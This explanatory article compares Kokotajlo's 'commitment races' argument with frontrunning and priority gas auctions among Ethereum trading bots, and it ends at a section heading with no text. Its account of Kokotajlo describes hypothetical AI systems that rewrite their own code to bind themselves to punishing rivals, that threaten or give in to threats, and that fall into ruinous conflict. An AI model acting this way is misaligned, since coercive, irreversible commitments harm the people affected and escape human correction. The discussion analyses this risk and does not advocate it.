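# What frontrunning races on public blockchains reveal about commitment races among automated agents

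## What is a commitment race, and what do blockchain bots race for?

In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before the others do, even if it knows less as a result. A commitment here means a step that binds an agent to a future action and that others may learn of and respond to. The idea comes from bargaining theory, and some writers on artificial intelligence worry that advanced AI systems could fall into such races with one another. Something close to a commitment race has taken place on public blockchains since 2017, as trading programs, or bots, compete to get their transactions placed ahead of their rivals'. Anyone can look up much of what these bots did and what it cost them.

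The game of Chicken is a simple example of the logic of commitment. Ann and Ben drive toward each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or keep going straight. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben swerves | Ben holds course |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Ann holds course | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Ann does best to swerve if she expects Ben to hold course, since −1 is better than −10, and to hold course if she expects him to swerve. The same is true for Ben, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which of them will swerve.

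Now Ann pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window, where Ben can see it. She can no longer swerve, so Ben must choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for driving straight. He swerves, and Ann gets +1 because she gave up an option. This works only if Ben sees it in time. If he is throwing out his own wheel at the same moment, both get −10, the worst outcome in the table, even though the same move would beat any driver who was watching.

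Throwing out the wheel is worthwhile only if the other driver is unlikely to do the same. Suppose Ann has to decide without knowing what Ben has done. Call *q* the chance that Ben throws out his wheel without looking, and assume that if neither driver does so, both swerve. Throwing out her wheel gives Ann an average of (1 − *q*) − 10*q*. Keeping it gives her −*q*, because she yields if he has thrown his. The first is larger whenever *q* is below one in ten. If both drivers reason this way, the balance point is for each to throw out the wheel one time in ten. They then crash once in a hundred games, and each averages −0.1, which is worse than the 0 they would get if both kept their wheels. A worse crash lowers the threshold but never to zero. If the crash payoff is −1,000 instead of −10, for example, the threshold is one in a thousand.

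Bargaining often works the same way. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the bet is irrevocable and the seller knows about it. Making the bet irrevocable is harder than it looks, because the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel it.

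Schelling also described what happens when both sides commit to incompatible demands. In his example, a buyer and a seller bargain by letter, and an offer binds its sender once signed, even though the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer signs an offer of $16,000 while the seller's letter insisting on $19,000 is already in the post. Both are bound, so there is no sale. A party that cannot receive messages may even have the advantage, since no message from the other side can deter it from committing.

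### Kokotajlo's argument

The AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) applied this reasoning to artificial agents in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. The post was meant to generalise a problem that, according to Kokotajlo, people had been thinking about since at least 2009. Its argument has five steps.

1. Some agents choose entirely on the basis of expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrow sense: they give no weight to how their present options came about, so it makes no difference to them that a threat was malicious in the first place.
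2. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat or a fixed demand whenever giving in costs less than resisting, unless its reputation is worth more to it than the loss. By the same reasoning it threatens others when it expects them to give in and not to retaliate. Kokotajlo's words for the two tendencies are "cowards" and "bullies".
3. Among such agents, then, whoever commits first can largely control what the later ones do, and each has a reason to commit early.
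4. An agent that commits early has had less time to study the world, the other agents and the theory of bargaining itself.
5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may commit to incompatible things, and since the commitments bind, nobody can back out when the clash comes to light.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. An agent known never to give in to bullying would give bullies no reason to try, but this policy is itself a commitment and needs a definition of bullying. In the main example in *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Because their definitions differ, they end up in all-out war when they meet years later.

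The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are rival formulas for a fair split, and they can disagree even in simple cases. Suppose two agents divide 100 units of some good, and the second has no use for more than 50. Nash's formula maximises the product of the two gains, which gives 50 to each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, which is about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. If the first agent asks for 67 in good faith and the second has committed to punishing any demand over 50, they can end up fighting without either being malicious or unreasonable.

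"First" in this argument refers to the order in which agents learn of each other's commitments, not to clock time. In Schelling's exchange of letters, the seller may have signed a day before the buyer, but this did not help the seller because the buyer signed without knowing about it. Conversely, an agent that can predict another's commitment, by reading its code or simulating its reasoning, has in effect learned of the commitment before it is made and may yield in advance. *The Commitment Races problem* therefore treats acausal bargaining, in which agents never communicate but adjust to what they can work out about each other, as especially dangerous. Bluffing is impossible in this setting, and while an agent keeps thinking, others may be drawing conclusions. Such agents also have a reason to become "updateless", which means fixing a policy for all situations at the outset and sticking to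 it whatever they learn later. Kokotajlo likens this to making a whole set of commitments at once.

One of the three objections the post considers is that capable agents would foresee the bad outcome and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo answers that agents weigh their wish to think longer against the gain from committing sooner, and that this gain pushes them to commit earlier, so they may commit before they are wise. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns, a pot grows with every turn, and either can end the game by taking the larger share. Both players gain if play continues, but each gains by stopping just before the other does.

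A second objection appeals to experience. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, so why expect them among machines? The reply has several parts:

- An AI system could make a drastic commitment by altering its own code, which no human can do at will.
- It could also make the commitment credible more easily.
- Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are.
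- Reputation may restrain them less, partly because they may not believe that they live among other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness.
- Humans do fight ruinous conflicts, above all where no authority stands over them, and AI systems ought to do better than that.

The point about reputation is the most speculative of these. Many AI systems that dealt with each other repeatedly would have reputations to protect, as firms do. But repetition alone doesn't solve the problem. Kokotajlo cites the folk theorem of game theory, under which repeated play can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including ones where the first to commit takes most of the gains.

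The third objection is that an agent gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other now-or-never arguments, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not count on it. He begins the post by describing his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and ends it unsure whether the problem is a big one, although a note from September 2020 lists it among the most important things to think about. Later writers have disputed whether capable agents would be caught in such a race.

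Kokotajlo's evidence consists of thought experiments and a few anecdotes, including one about a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until she got candy. Blockchains can provide measurements of a partly similar contest. The bots are far simpler than the agents Kokotajlo had in mind, and they usually race for a trade, whereas a bully in Chicken races to make another agent submit. A bot whose trade runs first has the money even if no other agent learns of its move and gives way.

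### How a transaction gets its place in line

A blockchain is a ledger of which many computers keep synchronized copies. Users change it by sending transactions, which are signed instructions to pay someone or run a program. The network adds transactions in batches called blocks. Transactions within a block take effect in order, each acting on the state left by the one before. On Ethereum, where most of the early racing took place, the programs are called smart contracts. They are stored on the ledger and run whenever a transaction calls them.

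A transaction waits in a mempool before it enters a block. Anyone who runs a node can read the public mempool, so a rival can see a pending trade and react to it. Senders can avoid this by submitting transactions privately. The Defiant's *What is Maximal Extractable Value (MEV)?* gives the example of Flashbots Protect, a service that keeps submitted transactions out of public view.

A pending transaction does not yet bind its sender. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) explains that every Ethereum transaction carries a serial number, and that the sender can issue another with the same number and a higher fee. Only one of the two can enter the ledger, and block producers normally prefer the one that appears to pay more. So a bid in the public mempool is visible, like Ann's steering wheel lying in the road, but its sender can still raise it.

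Who decides the order of transactions depends on the network. On Ethereum, miners originally did, winning the right to produce blocks by using computing power. Since September 2022, validators have done so, putting down a deposit and taking turns. Most validators now leave assembling the block to a specialist called a block builder, which bids to have its block used. *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, would write this division of labour into the protocol. Developers plan to activate it on a public test network on 15 December 2026 but have not yet set a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). On most rollups, which are cheaper networks that settle on Ethereum, a single operator called the sequencer orders all transactions.

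Senders pay for computation in units of gas. The price per unit is a base fee, which the protocol sets and then destroys, plus a priority fee, which goes to the validator and can buy an earlier place in the block. *Gas and fees*, a page of Ethereum's official documentation, gives the example of a simple payment that uses 21,000 units of gas. The base fee is 10 gwei, or billionths of an ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), and the priority fee is 2 gwei. The sender pays 21,000 × (10 + 2) = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ETH, of which the validator receives 0.000042 ETH.

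A transaction can also fail partway. The network then undoes all its effects, which is called a revert, but the sender still pays for the computation used. A transaction that never gets into a block incurs no fee. The same rule holds on Base, a large rollup, according to Base's *Fees, Ordering, and Lifecycle*. The loser of a race therefore pays a fee whenever its attempt lands in a block, and the ledger keeps a public record of the attempt.

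### What there is to win

Much of the profit that bots race for comes from decentralised exchanges, which are smart contracts for swapping one token for another. Many are automated market makers, which hold a reserve of two assets and set the price from the balance between them, so each purchase of an asset raises its price for the next buyer. A trade on one exchange can therefore move its price away from the prices on other exchanges, and whoever trades next can profit from the difference.

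On a blockchain, arbitrage can avoid the usual risk. An ordinary arbitrageur buys in one market and may then be unable to make the planned sale in another. In atomic arbitrage, a smart contract makes both trades in a single transaction and undoes the purchase if the sale fails. Daian and colleagues give the example of a bot that buys a token for 2 ETH and sells it for 3 ETH. Either both trades go through or neither does, so the most the bot can lose is a fee. The sums can be large. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, gives the example of a trader who turned 1,000 ETH into 1,045 ETH in one transaction by using a price gap between two exchanges.

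Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. In principle, one could compute it from the state of the ledger by working out the profit from every ordering of every subset of the pending transactions and taking the largest figure. In practice nobody can search them all, so Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, separate this potential value from the smaller amount that somebody actually captures. The term began as "miner extractable value" in Daian and colleagues' paper, but a trader under the name pmcgoohan had already warned on Reddit in August 2014, a year before Ethereum opened, that miners could insert their own trades around a customer's. Independent operators called searchers now do much of the extracting, using bots that look for such profit and send transactions to capture it.

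The kinds of trade differ in where the bot's transaction sits relative to somebody else's, and in who pays for the profit.

Frontrunning means getting in ahead of a pending transaction to profit from it. Suppose a searcher broadcasts the arbitrage above, which turns 2 ETH into 3 ETH. A second bot reads it in the public mempool, copies it, replacing the searcher's address with its own, tests that the copy makes money, and sends it with a higher priority fee. The copy runs first and earns 1 ETH less the fee. By the time the original runs, the price gap has closed, so it reverts and the searcher still pays a fee. Bots that copy any profitable transaction in this way, without needing to understand it, are called generalised frontrunners.

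Backrunning means placing a transaction directly after someone else's. For example, suppose an exchange pool holds 100 ETH and 1,320 tokens, charges no trading fees, and keeps the product of the two reserves constant, a common design. A user spends 10 ETH. The pool now holds 110 ETH, so it must hold 1,200 tokens, and the user receives 120. The price in the pool has risen from about 0.076 to about 0.092 ETH per token. If another exchange still sells the token at the old price, a bot can buy 120 tokens there for 9.09 ETH and sell them into the pool for 10 ETH, gaining 0.91 ETH. The user still has 120 tokens, and prices on the two exchanges match again. Most arbitrage is backrunning, and it is useful because it keeps prices consistent.

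A sandwich trade puts a frontrun and a backrun around the same victim. In the same pool, a bot sees the user's 10 ETH order coming and first buys 120 tokens with 10 ETH of its own. The user's order then runs at a worse price and gets 100 tokens instead of 120. The bot sells its 120 tokens back for 11.80 ETH, making a profit of 1.80 ETH. Users can limit their losses by setting a minimum number of tokens, below which their order reverts. Unlike the atomic arbitrageur, the bot also takes the risk that other transactions may come between its two trades, because it submits them as separate transactions.

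Frontrunning and sandwich trades depend on seeing a pending order. Rollups generally have no public mempool, and in the research that Mancino and Sevim survey, traditional sandwich trades do not occur on them. Backrunning requires only the state after the last transaction, so it is common both on rollups and on chains with public mempools.

### Price, speed and number of attempts

Many bots can spot the same gap, but usually only one can exploit it. They compete on three things, and how much each matters depends on the ordering rule.

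The most visible race is over price. Validators usually order transactions from the highest bid to the lowest, and *Time Is Money* (2026) points out that this starts a bidding war in which the winner may have to spend the reward on its bid. Unlike in an ordinary auction, losers may also have to pay. A losing transaction may still enter the block and revert, which costs its sender only part of the bid because a reverted trade uses less gas than a completed one. Daian and colleagues named this contest the priority gas auction after watching bots outbid each other in the public mempool.

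Speed decides which transaction goes first where the rule is first come, first served, as on some rollups, and it also breaks ties between equal bids. Stock traders buy speed by placing servers inside the exchange's building and sending orders over private fibre or microwave links. This works less well on a rollup, according to *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025), because messages to the sequencer pass through public gateways and relays that add random delays. A faster connection therefore improves a trader's chances of being first but does not guarantee it.

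Even where fees set the order, an earlier transaction can beat one that pays more. Base used to sort each two-second block entirely by fee, which ruled this out within a block. In 2025 it began to build each block in smaller slices, so a transaction that arrives in time for an early slice can beat a higher-paying one that arrives for a later slice. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (2026) reports that in August 2025, a higher-fee attempt reverted within two slices after the winner in 9.8 to 11.9 per cent of the contested trades that a bot captured. The range reflects two ways of guessing which trade a failed transaction was meant to capture, since reverted transactions leave little trace of their target.

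Finally, where arrival times are partly random, a trader can send several copies of the same transaction and hope that one arrives first. Capponi and Zhu call duplicates "a costly substitute for speed". Their cost depends on the network. If a trade is worth $10 and a failed copy costs one cent, another copy pays for itself if it raises the chance of winning by at least a tenth of a percentage point. If a failed copy costs $1, another copy has to raise the chance by at least ten percentage points.

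Bots also send many transactions because they do not yet know whether there is anything to win. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, explain this with a bookshop. The shop is going to put a first edition on sale for $400 at a time nobody knows, and a collector will pay $500 for it. The shop's website updates only every ten minutes. Alice waits for the update and then competes on price by making an offer with a large tip. Bob competes on the number of attempts by querying the live inventory repeatedly and buying the book if a query finds it. The shop's system has to process all the queries that find nothing. A customer with a faster connection than Alice's would be competing on speed.

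Bob's queries correspond to speculative transactions, which a bot sends before its operator knows whether a profit exists. The smart contract looks for a price gap while it runs, trades if it finds one, and otherwise stops or reverts. A sender of duplicates has already found a trade and is gambling on arrival time. With a speculative transaction, the sender gives up knowledge to be early, which is the trade-off in the fourth step of Kokotajlo's argument, although each attempt risks only a fee.

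## How did bots bid against each other in priority gas auctions?

In the early races on Ethereum, bots competed mostly on price, and a single auction could draw dozens of bids within seconds. The ledger contains almost none of these bids because at most one per bot reaches the block. To study the bidding, Daian and colleagues had to record the bids while they were still pending.

### Recording bids that the ledger discards

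They modified Ethereum's node software to log unconfirmed transactions and ran it on six nodes with synchronised clocks, in data centres around the world. Each node was connected to about 256 others and logged an observation whenever one of them passed on a transaction. In nine months the nodes recorded 708,385,840 observations. Each transaction typically generated hundreds of these, so there were far fewer bids than observations.

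Storing every Ethereum transaction was impractical, so the team kept a watch list of suspected bots. An account joined the list if it had made the kind of arbitrage trade they were studying, or if it replaced a transaction with one paying about ten times the going rate. Whenever a high-value replacement appeared, a script treated all activity by listed accounts around that time as one auction.

This method misses any bidder who is not on the list, and it can lump unrelated activity together. But auctions came only every few hours, and a manual check suggested that most of the groupings were genuine. To reduce noise further, the team excluded from its statistics any bot that made fewer than four bids in an auction, a filter that also removes bots that make one strong bid and stop. Not all six nodes ran for the whole nine months, and the team gave up some timing precision to save money.

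Daian and colleagues measured revenue only for "pure revenue" trades, atomic arbitrages that leave the bot with a gain in every asset it traded. On the exchanges they covered, these trades had brought in over $6 million by early 2019, a lower bound on total arbitrage revenue. In an active early period, bots often made more than 1,000 of these trades a day, for a daily total of 10 to 100 ETH. That total later settled at 1 to 10 ETH. Bots took most of the opportunities uncontested.

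The researchers also influenced the market they were measuring. In August 2017 they published a warning about arbitrage bots and ran one themselves to show that the profits were real. It succeeded in 58 per cent of its attempts. They calculated an expected profit of 8.32 ETH a day, then about $2,500, based on 45 opportunities a day, a gain of 0.32 ETH per success and a loss of 0.004 ETH per failure. Most of the profitable bots in their later data appeared shortly after the warning, and their own bot soon could no longer compete.

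### Eighty-five bids for one mistake

On 15 November 2018, someone on an exchange called TokenStore offered to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at ten times the market price, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the tokens for 0.14 ETH and sell them to this person for 0.93 ETH in one transaction. The prize was 0.79 ETH, or about $267, plus some leftover tokens of little value.

Two bots competed for it. Bot A made 42 bids in 13.4 seconds, and Bot B made 43 in 12.1 seconds. The table shows each bot's first two and last two bids, and the two bids that entered the block.

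| Seconds after first bid | Bot | Bid (gwei per unit of gas) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | A | 25.10 | replaced |
| 1.593 | B | 25.00 | replaced |
| 1.624 | B | 28.75 | replaced |
| 1.679 | A | 28.81 | replaced |
| 4.949 | A | 134.02 | entered the block and won |
| 5.599 | B | 133.76 | entered the block and failed |
| 13.383 | A | 5,834.77 | too late |
| 13.416 | A | 7,716.48 | too late |
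| 13.462 | B | 7,701.08 | too late |
| 13.759 | B | 8,856.24 | too late |

Bot A's winning transaction used 113,265 units of gas at 134.02 gwei, so its fee was 0.0152 ETH (about $5), or 2 per cent of the prize. Bot B's transaction reverted because the offer was gone, but it still used 33,547 units of gas, which cost the bot 0.0045 ETH (about $1.50).

The winning bid was far below the highest. Ethereum miners at that time put together a draft of the block before doing the computation needed to complete it. Daian and colleagues infer that the successful miner fixed its draft about five seconds into the auction. Neither bot could see this, so both kept raising their bids for another eight seconds.

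Both bots would have lost money on those later bids. At the winner's gas use, a bid of 8,856.24 gwei comes to 1.003 ETH, so Bot B would have lost 0.21 ETH even after winning the prize. Bot A would have paid 0.26 ETH for its losing bid of 7,716.48 gwei. The miner would have collected 1.26 ETH from the two bots instead of 0.02 ETH.

Bidding more than the prize is worth can still make sense at that stage. If Bot B had stopped at 7,701 gwei and lost, it would have owed 0.26 ETH. Raising once more and winning would have cut its loss to 0.21 ETH. Game theorists call this situation a dollar auction, after a game in which people bid for a dollar and the losers have to pay too. The loser of a gas auction pays only part of its bid, which weakens the incentive to keep raising but doesn't remove it.

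Each of Bot B's published bids is 25 gwei multiplied by a power of 1.15. The bid that entered the block is 25 × 1.15¹², and the last is 25 × 1.15⁴². Bot B's 43 bids include 42 raises, which matches the final exponent, so Bot B seems to have raised by exactly 15 per cent every time, whatever Bot A did. Each of Bot A's published bids after its first is 0.2 per cent above 25 gwei multiplied by some power of 1.15.

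Bot A's winning bid of 134.02 reached the monitoring nodes 0.65 seconds before Bot B's bid of 133.76. The bids may have been sent in the opposite order, since messages take different routes through the network. But if Bot A did bid first, its program was anticipating a bid that Bot B had not yet made. In that case, Bot B's fixed plan did not deter Bot A and only made Bot B cheap to beat.

### A model of the auction

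Daian and colleagues turned what they saw into a formal game. They concentrated on two players, since most of the auctions they observed had two serious bidders. The game has these rules:

- A player can bid at any moment, and there are no rounds.
- Each player sees the other's bids only after a delay.
- The auction ends when the next block arrives, at a random time. The average wait is 15 seconds, and it is still 15 seconds however long the auction has already lasted.
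- A player has to wait a short interval between its own raises, because nodes limit how fast anyone can send replacements.
- Each raise must exceed the player's own last bid by a minimum proportion. Parity, the most common node software at the time, required 12.5 per cent. A player can beat its rival's bid by as little as it likes.
- The opening bid must be high enough to get a transaction into a block at all.
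- The winner pays its bid, and the loser pays part of its own last bid.

The bots bid early and often because the auction ends at a random time. If everyone knew when the block would arrive, each bot could wait until the last instant and make one bid that nobody had time to answer. That bid would have to be close to the full value of the prize, and Daian and colleagues expected such bidding to become normal on chains with regular blocks. With a random ending, a bot that holds back may find that a rival has already won with a tiny bid. The risk at any single moment is small, though, because a block has only a 2.6 per cent chance of arriving in any given 0.4 seconds.

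### Raising blindly or waiting to react

The bots that Daian and colleagues observed often used one of two bidding methods. A blind raiser follows a schedule fixed in advance. It starts at some bid *b* and raises by a fraction *f* at regular intervals, so after *k* raises it bids *b*(1 + *f*)ᵏ. Common values of *f* were 12.5, 21 and 70 per cent. A reactive counterbidder waits until it sees a higher bid and then tops it by as little as the rules allow. It stops when winning would cost more than the prize plus what it would owe if it lost.

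Reacting is better than raising blindly if the counterbidder sees bids quickly, since it uses information that a blind raiser ignores. Suppose the counterbidder sees each bid immediately but must wait 0.4 seconds before raising again. It loses only if a block arrives during that gap. Its expected profit is 0.974*r* − 0.026*c*, where *r* is what it gains by winning and *c* is what it pays if it loses. This is positive for almost any prize worth bidding for.

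The result reverses when the counterbidder sees bids too late. Suppose a blind raiser starts at 100 gwei and raises its bid by 15 per cent every 0.1 seconds, while the counterbidder sees each bid 0.15 seconds late and tops it by 1 gwei. At 0.15 seconds the counterbidder answers the bid of 100 with 101, but the blind raiser is already at 115. At 0.25 seconds the counterbidder answers 115 with 116, but the blind raiser is already at 132. The blind raiser is ahead whenever the block arrives. If the counterbidder saw bids after 0.02 seconds instead, it would be ahead about four fifths of the time.

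Daian and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the counterbidder's delay is longer than the interval between the blind raiser's bids, every deterministic rule for reactive counterbidding does worse than some blind schedule. The blind raiser needs to know its rival's rule in advance, because its steps must be large enough to beat the expected reply. The proof does not cover a rival that bids at random, or one that learns the schedule and bids ahead of it, as Bot A may have done.

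Blind raising partly resembles the early commitments in Kokotajlo's argument, since the bot gives up the chance to learn from its rival in order to act sooner. But the schedule doesn't bind the bot, because its operator can program it to stop at any point. The bot benefits because its rival has poor information about the auction. A rival that learned of the schedule would have no reason to give way and might profit from knowing it.

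Bots seem to have become faster over time, as one would expect, since speed decides which method wins. Their average delay fell, and the number of raises per bot grew from at most ten in most early auctions to many more later. The raise counts are better evidence than the delays because the monitoring nodes could not time bids very precisely.

Bots also made high bids cheaper by using less gas. Miners ranked transactions only by the price per unit of gas, so a bot that needed fewer units could offer more for each one with the same money. Some of the researchers had released GasToken, a tool that let users store up gas when it was cheap and claim a refund later. After its release, the gas used per trade fell sharply, and Daian and colleagues describe the tool as a requirement for competing in this market.

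### A truce backed by a threat

Every raise reduces the winner's profit, so two bots that meet often would do best to take turns instead of bidding against each other. To arrange this privately, their operators would have to give up their anonymity. Daian and colleagues found an equilibrium in which bots restrain each other through the bidding alone.

In this equilibrium the bots take turns bidding at set times, each raising by the minimum. If either bids too early or too much, the other immediately bids the full value of the prize plus the cost of losing, so neither can profit. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger because one departure from the pattern ends all cooperation. Each bot has to expect the other to behave this way, but they do not need to communicate.

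The truce depends mainly on how quickly cheating is punished. Daian and colleagues estimated from their data that turns lasted about 0.4 seconds and that a bot could react within 0.1 seconds. A bot that bids out of turn profits only if a block arrives during that tenth of a second, which has a 0.7 per cent chance of happening. Otherwise it pays the loser's fee. If it waits its turn, it keeps a roughly even chance of being ahead when the block arrives. They calculated that with these numbers, cooperating is more profitable than cheating at every stage of the auction.

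Cooperation between the bots breaks down when they react more slowly. In one example, turns last two seconds and punishment takes three, so cheating becomes profitable at some stage. A bot that expects its rival to cheat on the next turn does better by cheating now, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn.

The punishment works like the threats in a commitment race. After one bot cheats, its rival might still make some money with a small counterbid, but the punishing bid leaves nothing to win. The proof shows that neither bot gains by changing its plan as long as the other sticks to its own, but not whether punishing is a bot's best move once its rival has cheated. A bot programmed to punish automatically avoids that problem, but its rival cannot read the program and has to guess from past auctions what it will do.

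Two findings led Daian and colleagues to think that real bots had moved towards such a truce. One was that bots raised by many different amounts early on, but over time their typical raise settled almost entirely at either 12.5 per cent, the minimum, or 15 per cent. The model predicts minimum raises. The cluster at 15 per cent is harder to explain, and Ari Juels, one of Daian's co-authors, said in a 2019 talk that the team did not fully understand it.

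Minimum raises are weak evidence of cooperation, though. A reactive counterbidder also raises by the minimum when its rival is only slightly ahead. Even a selfish bot gains little from a big jump if a fast rival will top it within a tenth of a second, since the jump only makes winning more expensive for both. A bot that punished its rival for jumping ahead would be better evidence, but there is no such punishment among the listed bids of the November auction. Near the end, Bot A raised by 32 per cent in one bid, and Bot B continued with two raises of 15 per cent.

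Across 138,948 pure revenue trades, the median winner kept 65 per cent of the revenue after paying its fee. Most of those trades had only one bidder, so this figure is weak evidence of what winners kept in auctions. It also leaves out the cost of servers and the fees for failed attempts, so it overstates what the bots earned as a group.

Daian and colleagues therefore looked separately at about 2,100 contested trades. Many winners made almost no profit, but winners on average kept more than half of the revenue. If the bots had competed as hard as they could, nearly all of it would have gone to miners. A simpler explanation is that bids started very low and the block often arrived before they had climbed far. Bot A's opening bid in November would have cost it only 0.4 per cent of the prize, and it would have needed 48 raises of 12.5 per cent each to bring that cost up to the full prize.

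Daian and colleagues conclude only that the bots became more cooperative over time, in a way that the model roughly describes. They do not claim that the bots were playing the model's exact equilibrium. The bots were not cooperating perfectly, since they still bid against each other. Conditions favoured cooperation, because a few bots dominated the market for long periods and kept meeting each other.

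### Traders who open high

By late 2020, Uniswap, an automated market maker, was the largest decentralised exchange. The traders who paid the highest fees there mostly did not raise their bids in response to competitors. *Price discovery on decentralized exchanges* (Capponi, Jia and Yu, 2026) concludes that traders with private information made a high first bid to deter competitors, which auction theorists call jump bidding.

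Private information here means anything that helps a trader predict the price before others do, such as early signals from derivatives markets. The researchers could not observe it directly, so they looked at whether the price on Binance, the largest centralised exchange, moved in the trader's favour after a trade. Capponi, Jia and Yu (2024), in *Price Discovery on Decentralized Exchanges*, an earlier version of the study, found that trades with high fees predicted these movements much better than trades with low fees. *An Anatomy of (On-Chain) Crypto Trading* (Yu, 2025) describes how the team checked that it had not picked out the informed traders with hindsight. The team identified informed traders from their past trades and found that these traders' later bids were still higher than other people's.

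To find out how these traders competed, Capponi and colleagues picked out trades with excessively high fees. They counted a fee as excessive if it exceeded the 75th percentile of fees in its block by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They then searched a record of the mempool for earlier versions of each trade. If the same sender had offered a lower fee for the same transaction within the previous five blocks, they counted the trade as part of a priority gas auction.

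| Trading pair | Escalated, among trades with excessive fees | Escalated, among other trades |
|---|---|---|
| ETH–USDT | 12.05% | 2.32% |
| WBTC–ETH | 15.21% | 3.39% |
| AAVE–ETH | 18.28% | 4.61% |
| LINK–ETH | 26.71% | 4.94% |

Between 12 and 27 per cent of the trades with excessive fees came from escalating bids. Capponi and colleagues attribute most of the rest to jump bidding.

Escalation was still four to five times as common among these trades as among the others, and the true share may be higher than the table shows. Nodes do not always pass on a bid that its sender has already replaced, so a record from one company's nodes can miss some bids in a fast auction. The method also checks only the trade that went through, so it does not count an auction if the winner bid once while two losers repeatedly outbid each other at lower prices.

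These results don't contradict those of Daian and colleagues, who excluded bots with fewer than four bids from their statistics on raises. The two studies also looked at different kinds of prize. Anyone could work out that the mistaken order on TokenStore was worth 0.79 ETH, so the other bot could learn nothing about its value from an opening bid. When a trader acts on private information, others don't know what the trade is worth, and a high bid can affect whether they compete.

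### Does a high opening bid commit the bidder?

If jump bidding works as Capponi and colleagues believe, a high opening bid keeps rivals out much as Ann's missing steering wheel made Ben swerve. Whether the bid is a commitment in the same sense depends on how firmly it binds the bidder and whether rivals respond to it.

A bid binds its sender to some extent, but less firmly than Ann was bound, since she could not get her steering wheel back. A sender can raise the fee on a pending transaction but cannot lower it. Capponi, Jia and Yu (2023) explain in *Price Discovery on Decentralized Exchanges* that to withdraw a trade, the sender has to replace it with an empty payment to itself at a still higher fee. Suppose a trade uses 113,265 units of gas, as Bot A's did, and the sender has bid 1,000 gwei. The trade would cost 0.113 ETH. An empty payment uses only 21,000 units, so cancelling at 1,125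 gwei would cost about 0.024 ETH, or roughly a fifth as much.

Because losers also pay, a bidder is more likely to raise its bid when challenged. Imagine a prize of 1 ETH and an opening bid that will cost 0.6 ETH if it wins. In the November auction, the losing transaction used about 30 per cent as much gas as the winning one. At that ratio, the opening bidder would owe 0.18 ETH if it lost, so it would do better to pay anything up to 1.18 ETH to win than to give up. A rival considering a bid of 0.61 ETH should therefore expect the first bidder to raise, and would gain at most 0.39 ETH even if it didn't. However, the opening bid commits the first bidder only to a minimum price, and it can decide later whether to raise.

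Capponi and colleagues give two reasons why rivals might stay out. First, a high bid suggests that the bidder values the trade highly, and a rival who expects to lose will not want to pay for a failed attempt. Second, rivals face the winner's curse. Someone who outbids a well-informed trader may be paying too much, since the informed trader presumably had a reason not to bid higher.

The data do not show that any bot stayed out of an auction. The table counts trades whose senders did not raise their bids, and a sender who faces no competition has no need to raise. To test whether high opening bids kept rivals out, one would have to compare how many rivals bid on similar opportunities with high and low opening bids.

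A high single bid can also have other explanations, and the same researchers first preferred one of them. In *The Information Content of Blockchain Fees*, Capponi, Jia and Yu (2022) found that senders had raised the fee within the same block for only about 1 per cent of executed orders, and took this as evidence against competition. They argued that traders were paying high fees so that a sudden rush of other transactions would not crowd them out. They also pointed out that trades with high fees tended to be profitable, whereas competition should have eliminated the profits.

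By 2023 they had changed their minds and read the lack of escalation as a sign that high bids were keeping competitors away. Their main argument against the older explanation is that a trader who only wants to get into the next block has no reason to pay for a place at the front. They also found that excluding the trades with excessive fees made the link between high fees and later price movements about a third weaker, so these trades did carry information. Both points suggest that traders were competing for position, but neither shows that they were trying to scare competitors off.

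A model in the appendix to the 2024 version shows how traders might bid high without any deterrence. Each of two traders may have private information, and neither knows whether the other has it. Suppose the trade is worth 100, the fee needed to enter the block is 10, and each trader has an even chance of being informed. An informed trader who bids 10 wins only if the other is uninformed. One who bids higher pays more but may beat an informed rival. In equilibrium, informed traders bid random amounts between 10 and 55, averaging about 38, nearly four times the minimum fee. They bid without seeing each other's bids, so neither can react to a high one.

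*Arbitrage on Decentralized Exchanges* (He, Yang and Zhou, 2025) models two arbitrageurs competing over a public price gap. The arbitrageurs also choose their fees at random, pay more when the gap is larger, and may ignore small gaps. The paper reports that data on actual trades fit these predictions. A high opening bid may therefore mean only that the potential profit was large.

From February 2021, Ethereum traders could submit orders to miners privately, which offers a partial test of whether they used public bids to deter rivals. A hidden bid cannot deter a rival, so traders who rely on deterrence should prefer the public mempool. In the months that followed, public trades with high fees still predicted price movements better than private trades did, which suggests that many informed traders had stayed public. But private trades made up only around 20 per cent of volume at that point,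 and some traders may have stayed only because they had not got round to switching.

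## How much value did the races destroy?

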